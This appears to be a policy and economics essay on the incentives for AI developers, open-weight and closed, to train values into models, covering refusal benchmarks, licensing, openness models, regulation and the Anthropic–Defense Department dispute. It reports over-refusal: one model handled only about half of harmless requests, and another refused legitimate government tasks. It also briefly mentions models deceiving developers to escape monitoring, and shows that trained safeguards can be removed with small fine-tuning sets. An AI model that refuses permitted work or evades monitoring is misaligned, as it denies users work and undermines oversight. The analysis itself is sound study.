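A rival with no deliberate values is hard to find. Thinking Machines Lab published scores for several models on FORTRESS, a test that pairs harmful requests about weapons and violence with similar-looking harmless ones. The left column shows how well each model handled the harmful requests, and the right column shows how well it handled the harmless ones.

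| Model | Weights | Harmful requests | Harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Open | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | Open | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Open | 71.3% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | Open | 65.6% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 36.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Closed | 82.4% | 98.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 96.0% | 55.1% |

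All five open models also refused at least 98% of the plainly harmful requests in a simpler test. Their developers had trained them to refuse, as developers of closed models do, though DeepSeek complied much more often under pressure.

Claude Fable 5 responded well to little more than half of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so a company whose ordinary work involves such requests would have a strong reason to leave. But GPT-5.6 Sol did well on both the harmful requests and the harmless ones, so that company could switch to another closed model without giving up the safeguards. Claude Fable 5's caution could also come from post-training or from filters around the model, and the experiments with reflections in pretraining found little or no extra over-refusal.

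Some buyers see a model's character as a reason to choose it. Kulp reports that the security company Tanium, which was unsure about passing Chinese models on to its customers, was evaluating Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling. In its product announcement, Thinking Machines Lab says it trained Inkling to admit uncertainty and to answer directly on subjects that other models may censor. The company probably expected some customers to value these traits, since it would otherwise have had little reason to advertise them.

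Open-weight rivals have clearly taken business by being cheaper. There is no comparable evidence that customers chose them because a competitor's model had too many values, and Cursor's published criteria for choosing a base model didn't mention values. For most customers, both the nuisance and the assurance of built-in values seem minor compared with price. Still, a developer that gives up capability for the sake of its values is vulnerable to open-weight competition, because a small loss matters most when a free model is only four months behind.

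### Why developers give their models away

An open-weight developer still sells access to its model, and releasing the weights can make up for a shortage of computing power. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. In *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Krywko (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who points out that American export controls limit Chinese companies' access to chips. Once the weights are public, other companies can serve the model on chips that Moonshot could not have bought.

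Companies that sell access to an open-weight model would normally keep the revenue, so Moonshot changed its licence. A business that sells access to K3 must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million over twelve months (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). According to the newsletter Interconnected, these agreements will probably include a share of the revenue. A company that runs K3 only for its own use pays nothing. Seven providers offered the model on the day of its release, most at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written.

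Others make money from services around the model. Alibaba charges customers to run its Qwen models on its cloud and, according to Interconnected, has tried offering the most advanced version only there. Thinking Machines Lab sells Tinker, a service for training models further, and initially offered Inkling on it at half price.

Firms also gain publicity from releasing open weights. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company opened its successors, which then gained a following among programmers. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, calls this kind of motive "strategic market openness," meaning that firms release models to compete for technological leadership more than out of generosity.

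Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so the rest of the return must come from future generations of models. They combined data from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, with the models' documentation. In their framework, a developer chooses how open to make a model, and then other firms decide which model to build on. More users generate more knowledge about what works, which helps the developer improve its next model and attract more users.

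That conclusion assumes that developers choose well. Jamison and Yu set the cost of openness at a level that makes the observed choices sensible, then work out how large the future benefits must be. If some companies release weights out of optimism or imitation, the method will count their mistakes as long-term value.

A developer's incentive to build in values depends more on where its revenue comes from than on whether its model is called "open". A licence like K3's lets Moonshot collect some revenue when a large host attracts customers with a well-behaved model, which raises s, Moonshot's share of the benefit. Moonshot collects nothing from a hospital that runs the model on its own servers. If most of the return on openness comes from the next generation of models, a scandal with the current one could drive away the users the developer hoped to reach by giving it away.

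### Openness makes it easier to stay and easier to leave

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study a developer that faces a new rival in the next period. By openness they mean everything a developer makes available for adapting its model, from documentation to the weights themselves. The game runs as follows:

1. The developer sets its licence fee and its level of openness.
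2. A downstream firm decides how much effort to put into adapting the model, then sells its product to users.
3. While running the product, the firm learns how this particular model behaves, which makes it cheaper to adapt the same family of models again.
4. A rival's model arrives, and the firm stays or switches.

Openness lowers the cost of adaptation in the second step, so the firm does more of it and learns more, which gives it a reason to stay with the original developer. But the tools and settings the developer publishes can also help the firm adapt the rival's model. Suppose, for example, that the firm's experience would save it $30,000 in adapting the developer's next model, while the published tools would save it $20,000 in adapting an otherwise equal rival. The firm would then stay. If the developer had published twice as much useful material, the saving on the rival could be $40,000,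 and the firm would leave.

Xu and colleagues find that the developer's best strategy depends on how much the firm learns from experience:

| Learning from experience | Licence fee | Openness | Next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak ("Harvest") | High | Full | The firm leaves |
| Moderate ("Defend") | High | Restricted | The firm stays |
| Strong ("Dominate") | Low | Partial, but greater than in Defend | The firm stays |

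When the firm learns little from using the model, keeping it as a customer would cost the developer too much, so the developer earns what it can before the rival arrives. When the firm learns a lot, a low fee is worthwhile because the firm uses the model heavily, becomes skilled with it and keeps paying in the next period.

A law that required full openness could backfire on the last of these developers. With everything published, the developer could no longer keep the firm as a customer, so it would lose its reason to charge a low fee. A higher fee might discourage more adaptation than the extra openness encouraged. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap. The trap can disappear if the firm's experience is useful with any model, which may be increasingly true of firms that test several models through a gateway.

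Their analysis leaves out values, but it suggests how values could affect downstream firms' loyalty. In the persona study, part of the benefit of early values appeared only when post-training used answers in the persona's voice. Those answers would be less useful with a model that lacked the persona, so a firm that had written thousands of them would have another reason to stay. That reason would weaken if the developer published its constitution, reflections and conversations, because a rival could then build the same persona. A developer that wants both loyalty and a reputation for openness might release the weights but keep the training text private.

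In Harvest, the developer doesn't expect to still have the customer next year, so it gains little from preventing a failure that would damage trust then. The companies most willing to release everything openly may therefore have the least commercial reason to pay for values whose benefits take time to appear.

### When a model becomes too good to give away

Meta released its Llama models with downloadable weights through 2025, but in April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark only through its own apps and an API. Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 156 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 150 for the best open-weight model at the time. OpenAI had already made a similar split in August 2025, when it released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which scores 141, and two days later the closed GPT-5, which scores 150.

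Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, offer an explanation for this pattern. A developer with a model of performance α₀ chooses an openness level ω between 0 and 1. A specialist firm then improves the model to performance α₁, which also determines revenue. The developer's profit is

[εω + δ(1 − ω)]·α₁ − α₀ω − c·α₁(1 − ω) − penalty

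δ is the share of revenue the developer can bargain for when the model is closed, and ε is the value of a good reputation when the model is open. The term α₀ω is the cost of releasing the model, including the cost of managing safety risks, and it grows with the model's ability. The constant c is the cost of running the model for customers, which they cover themselves if the model is open. A regulator can impose the penalty if openness falls below a threshold.

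The specialist finds an open model cheaper to improve, and its best choice is

α₁ = α₀ + ω·[1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω] / 2

With δ and ε both at 0.5, c at 0.1 and no penalty, the developer's profit comes to:

| Openness | Weak model (α₀ = 0.1) | Strong model (α₀ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.18 | −0.28 |

The developer does best by completely opening a weak model, because it isn't worth much without the specialist's improvements. But opening a strong model gives up revenue, since the model already sells well, and adds to the cost of release.

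With these figures, the effect of a penalty also depends on how the regulator defines openness. If a half-open model counted as open, a penalty of 0.3 would be just enough to make the strong model's developer choose half-openness over an openness level of 0.1. If only a fully open model counted, the developer would stay at 0.1 under the same penalty, and would withdraw the model if the penalty exceeded 0.32, since every option would lose money.

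Moonshot seems to contradict the pattern, because K3 and K3.1 Pro are its strongest models. The equation is consistent with this if running the model is expensive and reputation is valuable. With c at 0.5 and ε at 0.9, the strong model earns 0.13 if fully open and loses 0.01 if nearly closed. Those conditions fit a company short of chips and little known abroad better than they fit Meta. Meta's course has since become less clear, because Kulp reports that in August 2026 it released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, with a manifesto on the importance of openness.

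Values and filtering could please an open-weight developer's customers and also make a strong model less dangerous to publish. If Qiu and colleagues are right about the cost of release, this added safety could reduce the term α₀ω and make it profitable for the developer to release models it would otherwise keep closed.

### The only safeguard that travels

A developer with an API can screen requests, close a customer's account and replace a faulty model overnight. An open-weight developer can do none of this for copies that people run themselves. Whatever restraint it wants those copies to have must be in the weights when it publishes them. That is the best argument for building values into an open-weight model, but the same loss of control reduces the reward:

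| | Developer with an API | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Other safeguards | Can monitor and block use | None on downloaded copies |
| A mistake in the values | Can replace the model for everyone | Old copies remain in use |
| Who pays | Nearly every customer | Its own API customers, and some large hosts |
| Further training | On the developer's terms | By anyone, for any purpose |

Suppose an API developer and an open-weight developer each have a model whose misbehaviour would do $10 million of damage to its users, and built-in values could prevent all of it if left in place. The API developer's other safeguards already prevent 80% of the damage, so the values prevent the remaining $2 million. If the developer captures half of that value, it gains $1 million. The open-weight developer has no other safeguards, but 30% of the damage comes from users who train the values away, so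 the values prevent $7 million. If the developer captures a tenth of that value, it gains $700,000. In this invented case, the values prevent more than three times as much damage in the open model, but its developer gains less from them.

The good they do depends on how people use the weights. Constellation Research reports that Hugging Face counted 151,448 published derivatives of Qwen in August 2026, with about 180 to 210 new ones each day. Alibaba's own figure is more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). Not all derivatives are products. Many are compressed copies that run on cheaper machines, and others may have no users.

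But compression isn't meant to change a model's character, and neither is most specialist training. Specialist training weakens values without necessarily removing them, so a disposition in a Qwen base model could reach tens of thousands of derivatives whose makers never thought about it. A mistake in the base model's values could spread the same way. Someone who wants a model without the values will still make one, and others can use it once it has been published.

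### What open-weight developers have put into pretraining

In most published examples, developers remove harmful material from the pretraining data, which takes away an ability but doesn't teach the model a value. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss describes filtering out such material, especially hazardous knowledge about biology. OpenAI reused filters it had built for GPT-4o, which kept the cost low.

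The Swiss AI Initiative, a publicly funded effort led by the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, released its Apertus models in September 2025 with open weights and open training data. The team removed personal information and toxic text from the pretraining data and honoured website owners' requests to be excluded, even for pages collected before the request. It also changed the training method to reduce word-for-word memorisation. The team used a written charter to guide the model's behaviour, but applied it in post-training rather than pretraining. A public project doesn't need to capture a large share of the benefits it creates, since its purpose includes benefiting people who never pay. It would therefore be a natural place to try building values into a larger model from the start of pretraining.

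Moonshot's disclosure for K3.1 Pro is the most revealing about competition. Constantin reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training so that its release wouldn't push the limits of what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the results were:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
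| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal raised the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the released version is still far better at hacking than K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, so the removal probably affected only that stage.

DeepSeek's score limits how much protection Moonshot's restraint can provide, because an attacker who finds K3.1 Pro too weak at hacking can download V4.1-Flash instead. The score also limits what Moonshot loses through restraint. Moonshot gave up hacking ability but stayed level with Claude Opus 5.5 at ordinary coding. One developer's filtering adds little protection when the dangerous ability is already available for free, but much more when that developer would otherwise be the first to release it.

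Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation* mentions removing duplicates and low-quality data. In its announcement of Inkling, the company says it trained the model to an internal specification of safe behaviour, without placing that training in the base model. None of these disclosures describes pretraining on stories about admirable AIs, reflections or explanations of a constitution. Open-weight developers appear to have adopted the cheap technique that reduces the danger of a release and left character to post-training.

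### Values that spread through training data

A developer's values can also reach models that other companies train. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling's base model from scratch, but began post-training with synthetic examples generated by open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Wu (2026) describes this as a new way for Chinese models to enter foreign products, in addition to serving as the base for models from the American company Cognition and the British company Cosine.

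If Kimi's answers carry some of its dispositions, Inkling may have learned those dispositions along with the format of a good answer. The teacher-and-student experiments that Forethought cites make this plausible but don't show that it happened here. Training on the examples took a small fraction of the computation in Inkling's post-training, and most of the rest went to reinforcement learning.

The refusal scores show no sign that Inkling strongly inherited Kimi K2.5's behaviour. On the harmful requests in FORTRESS, Inkling scored 78.0%, compared with 54.1% for Kimi K2.5. Thinking Machines Lab also trained Inkling to answer directly about censored subjects, which would have countered any reluctance it had picked up. But refusals are among the easiest behaviours to change in post-training. A subtler tendency, such as how readily a model admits a mistake, could have carried over without anyone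 testing for it. To find out, someone would need to train a second Inkling from the same base model with examples from a different source.

Inheritance of this kind would widen the gap between what a model's values are worth and what its developer earns from them. If Moonshot spent money to make Kimi more honest, and Kimi's answers made ten other models slightly more honest, B would grow but Moonshot's revenue would not. Those ten models could also compete with Kimi for customers. A developer that cared only about profit would want to prevent this and might restrict the use of its model's output. One that also cared how other companies' models behave would have a reason to offer well-behaved text cheaply, because rivals short of training data might train on it and adopt its values without deciding to.

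## How laws and government buyers change the calculation

Governments can change most of the terms in the developer's calculation. Fines and lawsuits make failures more expensive, which increases A, the amount the developer saves by preventing them. Trustworthy public tests would raise s, the share of the benefit that the developer captures. A public buyer that objects to a model's values adds to L, the revenue lost from customers who wanted different ones. The rules in force in December 2026 do little to raise A or s, but one government has already cancelled a developer's contracts in a dispute partly about its model's values.

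### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers, the companies that develop general-purpose models and put them on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists four main duties: keeping technical documentation for regulators, informing downstream firms about the model, following a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content. The Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes a "systemic risk", and the provider must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and guard against theft. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

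Most of the academic evidence on built-in values comes from models too small to meet this test. The main models from Tice and colleagues took about 2 × 10²² operations to train, and those from Minder and colleagues took about half that. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the model's provider would have all the duties.

None of these duties depends on when the developer taught the model its values. A provider could reduce a risk with reflections in pretraining, chats in post-training or a filter around the finished product. The Act therefore adds to A only if teaching values during pretraining reduces the risk more cheaply or reliably than the alternatives.

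The rules treat corrections differently depending on when they are made. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, a developer's later training of its own model never creates a new model. A developer can therefore repeat midtraining to fix a bad value, and the result still legally counts as the same model. A new pretraining run would presumably create a new model, but the extra paperwork would cost very little compared with the run.

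A downstream firm becomes a provider only if its changes use more than a third of the original training computation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the lowest possible thresholds are a third of 10²³ operations for general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. A firm that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and new data. Harvey's 220,000 GPU-hours would amount to about 3 × 10²³ operations at the persona team's pretraining speed. If Kimi K3 took 10²⁵ operations to train, Harvey would have needed about ten times as much computation to become a provider.

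Computation is a poor measure of how much a firm has changed a model's values. About 45,000 tokens of contrary examples were enough to overturn the trading charter that Baines and colleagues had taught a model. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes about a millionth of the computation set by the lowest threshold, so a customer can remove a developer's values without taking on any of the developer's duties for the model.

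Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence must still publish the training summary, but they don't have to write the documentation for regulators and downstream firms unless the model poses systemic risk. Kimi K3's licence probably doesn't qualify, because it requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot.

### What the public summary reveals

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows that the training summary does little in practice to help buyers see which developers build in values, though in principle it could. OpenAI ticked a box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text and disclosed that it used synthetic data. It listed safety among the purposes of that data, along with reasoning, coding and several others. The form has no field for values or for the stage of training, and OpenAI wrote "N/A" in the optional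 comments on synthetic data, so a reader can't tell whether the training data included text about admirable AIs, or how much.

The form is more useful for tracing inherited behaviour. OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra. If researchers find an odd disposition in one of those models, they know to look for it in GPT-6 Astra.

### State laws in America

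Three American states regulate the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report such incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

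These requirements also don't depend on when in training a model learns its values, but SB 53 covers some of the failures that early values are meant to prevent. Its critical incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A developer that prevents such an incident avoids having to report it to the state, along with any publicity that follows.

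SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own published framework. If a developer promised in its framework to train certain values into its base models, buyers would therefore have some reason to believe it. But SB 53 defines large developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. A developer can also avoid the risk of a fine by not making the promise.

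The Illinois audits could do more for s, because buyers can't easily check for rare failures themselves. But auditors would have to test how the models behave, not just whether the company followed its procedures.

### Who pays for an accident

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective chatbot can claim against the company that sells it, and also against the model's developer if the model is defective. When both are liable, either may have to pay the full amount. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. Courts will have to decide how much fine-tuning counts as substantial.

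Suppose a small company with $1 million in assets sells a health chatbot, and the chatbot causes a $5 million injury. If only the company is liable, the developer pays nothing and the victim bears $4 million of the loss. If the developer is jointly liable, it pays that $4 million. Ten such cases a year among its customers would cost it $40 million. Built-in values that prevented one case in ten would save it $4 million a year, which counts towards A.

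Moving liability to the developer changes the developer's incentives most when downstream firms can't afford to pay damages, because a solvent firm can agree by contract to cover the developer's losses, or the developer can raise its fees, as in Tsoy's model. The developer may also find it cheaper to forbid medical uses or have the model refuse more requests than to improve the model's character.

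American courts are deciding case by case how far a model's developer is responsible for harm. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which followed the death of a teenage user, a federal judge in Florida allowed claims to proceed against the chatbot's maker and against Google as the alleged supplier of a component. The parties later settled, so the court didn't resolve that question.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It was reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). According to Axios, the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic warned that the inquiry could force it to change how it designs models (*The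 FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

If the FTC punished false claims about a model's values, honest claims would become more credible, which would raise s. The FTC has already acted against exaggerated claims about AI. DoNotPay, for example, paid $193,000 over its "robot lawyer" advertising. But if an investigation relied on a company's own records of failures, companies might publish fewer of them, leaving buyers with less evidence. The FTC hasn't announced any findings that show which effect is stronger.

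### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The US government is also a large customer. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the guidance for agencies, quotes both. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

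The first principle supports built-in honesty. The second adds to L for a developer whose constitution takes sides on contested questions. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) notes that the order gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of ideological bias. A constitution that tells a model to value justice could pass or fail depending on how an agency interprets the order's examples.

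The word "intentionally" could make it legally safer to leave a model's values to chance than to choose them. A developer that writes reflections on fairness has encoded values on purpose, unlike one that leaves its model with whatever opinions it absorbed from the web. This advantage is limited because agencies can also ask for bias test results, which would detect accidental opinions too. Publishing the constitution might satisfy the exception for judgments that users can readily see, but the guidance doesn't say so.

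Under the guidance, an agency that wants more than the usual model card and usage policy may ask what a developer did in pretraining and post-training that affects factual accuracy, and whether it changed the model to comply with another government's rules. The requirements apply even if the agency plans to modify the model. Vought tells agencies to make the key requirements material to the contract, so that they can terminate it if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) told its buyers to include the principles in new solicitations and orders.

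Agencies don't have to apply the requirements to models they get under a free open-source licence, though Vought advises them to check those models before use. This gives free models a small advantage over the ones agencies buy.

The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it. A developer that builds a political position into a base model to please this buyer could still be selling the model after the guidance expires. Making such adjustments in post-training, or in the instructions the agency gives the model, would be safer.

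### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The clearest case of a buyer objecting to a model's values is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War. In July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The Department was already using Claude Gov, a line of Anthropic models for national security work. Anthropic's terms prohibited using them for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Department demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two, and in early 2026 the Department designated it a supply chain risk.

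Two courts have reached opposite conclusions under different statutes. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree. The case was still going on in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

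The dispute was mostly about a contract. The California court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two prohibitions, because it couldn't see how the Department used the models or change them once they were installed. In the appeals ruling, which Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation* (2026) quotes at length, the majority also traced the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. The Department had bought Claude for more than a year while Anthropic trained it on a constitution, and had given it a high security clearance.

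But officials also objected to the training. Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt’s Decision to Label Anthropic as ‘Supply Chain Risk’* reports that Emil Michael, the Department's technology chief, complained of a policy preference "baked into the model through its constitution". The appeals court counted the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude as support for the designation, noting that they had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users.

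In one known case, the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The California court found that Anthropic had worked quickly to fix the problem, and nothing in the record showed that the agency was dissatisfied. The dissenting appeals judge wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

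Anthropic gave the court evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. Semafor quotes Michael as saying he did not want Lockheed Martin to design weapons with the model, though he had no objection to Boeing using it for commercial jets. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers later described narrower limits in the California case, saying contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department.

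Not all of this loss counts as L, because Anthropic would have refused the contract term even without the constitution. But if the appeals ruling stands, a developer that sells to the military must allow for the chance that officials will treat any trained refusal as a security risk, even one the developer has disclosed.

The case also shows why a developer might want built-in values in such a setting. On a classified network, training was Anthropic's only technical safeguard, much as it is for an open-weight developer. The buyer could test each model before using it, but had to accept whatever that training had produced.

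### China's content requirements

China regulates training data more directly. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power or national unity. Under the accompanying technical standard, TC260-003 (2024), later the basis of a national standard, developers are supposed to reject any data source with more than 5% illegal or harmful content. Those categories include politically forbidden material, so the filtering starts before pretraining.

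The standard also tests the finished service, which must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer and at most 5% of a set it should answer. The second test penalises over-refusal, which none of the American or European rules above do. A developer can meet both targets through post-training and filters around the service, so the tests don't require a politically loyal base model.

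Chinese developers that sell abroad have a commercial reason not to build political restrictions into their base models. China's generative AI measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, and foreign customers may dislike the restrictions. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025, the American search company Perplexity used about 40,000 prompts to train a version that would answer questions on censored topics. A developer could spare its foreign customers this work by adding the restrictions only to its domestic service.

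### Values that can pass everywhere

Governments agree on a few values and conflict on others:

| Value | US civilian agencies | US Defense Department | Public services in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary facts | Required | Encouraged | Required |
| Judgments on contested politics | Barred unless the user asks for them or can see them | Neutrality encouraged | Must follow official limits |
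| Refusing lawful military uses | Not covered | Unacceptable | Not covered |

A developer that wants to sell one base model everywhere has reason to choose thin values, which take no position on contested questions, such as "Don't hide your mistakes from the user", over something like a theory of social justice. Suppose each of ten governments independently has a 2% chance of objecting to any given clause of a constitution. A constitution with five clauses would then have a 36% chance of satisfying all ten governments, and one with twenty clauses would have less than a 2% chance. Real objections overlap, so the chance would fall more slowly than this, but each added clause still gives governments something else to object to.

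Shared values are safer still, because a government may require them anyway. For other values, a developer can use a switch or make a separate version for each market. A switch has to be open to inspection, because a secret setting that changed a model's loyalties would justify the fear of "hidden biases or backdoors" in the Defense Department's case against Anthropic. Customizable system instructions, by contrast, are among the controls that Vought's guidance says an agency may ask about.

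### When a state chooses the values

Governments can also demand values that a developer would not choose. Before designating Anthropic a risk, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that the Department might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without its restrictions. Removing a trained refusal takes more training, unlike removing a contract clause. But current evidence, such as the trading charter experiment, gives developers little reason to hope that deeply built-in values would make such an order harder to carry out.

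A government could use the same techniques to add its own doctrine. The documents would cost little to write, and a developer that already trains models on a constitution would struggle to argue that adding them was impractical. The developer could still refuse, but it might lose access to that country's market, as foreign companies that reject China's content rules do. If it trained the doctrine into the base model, firms in other countries that built on that model could inherit the doctrine without knowing it. Developers therefore have a reason to keep any state's political requirements in a separate, documented stage of post-training, which other customers can leave out.
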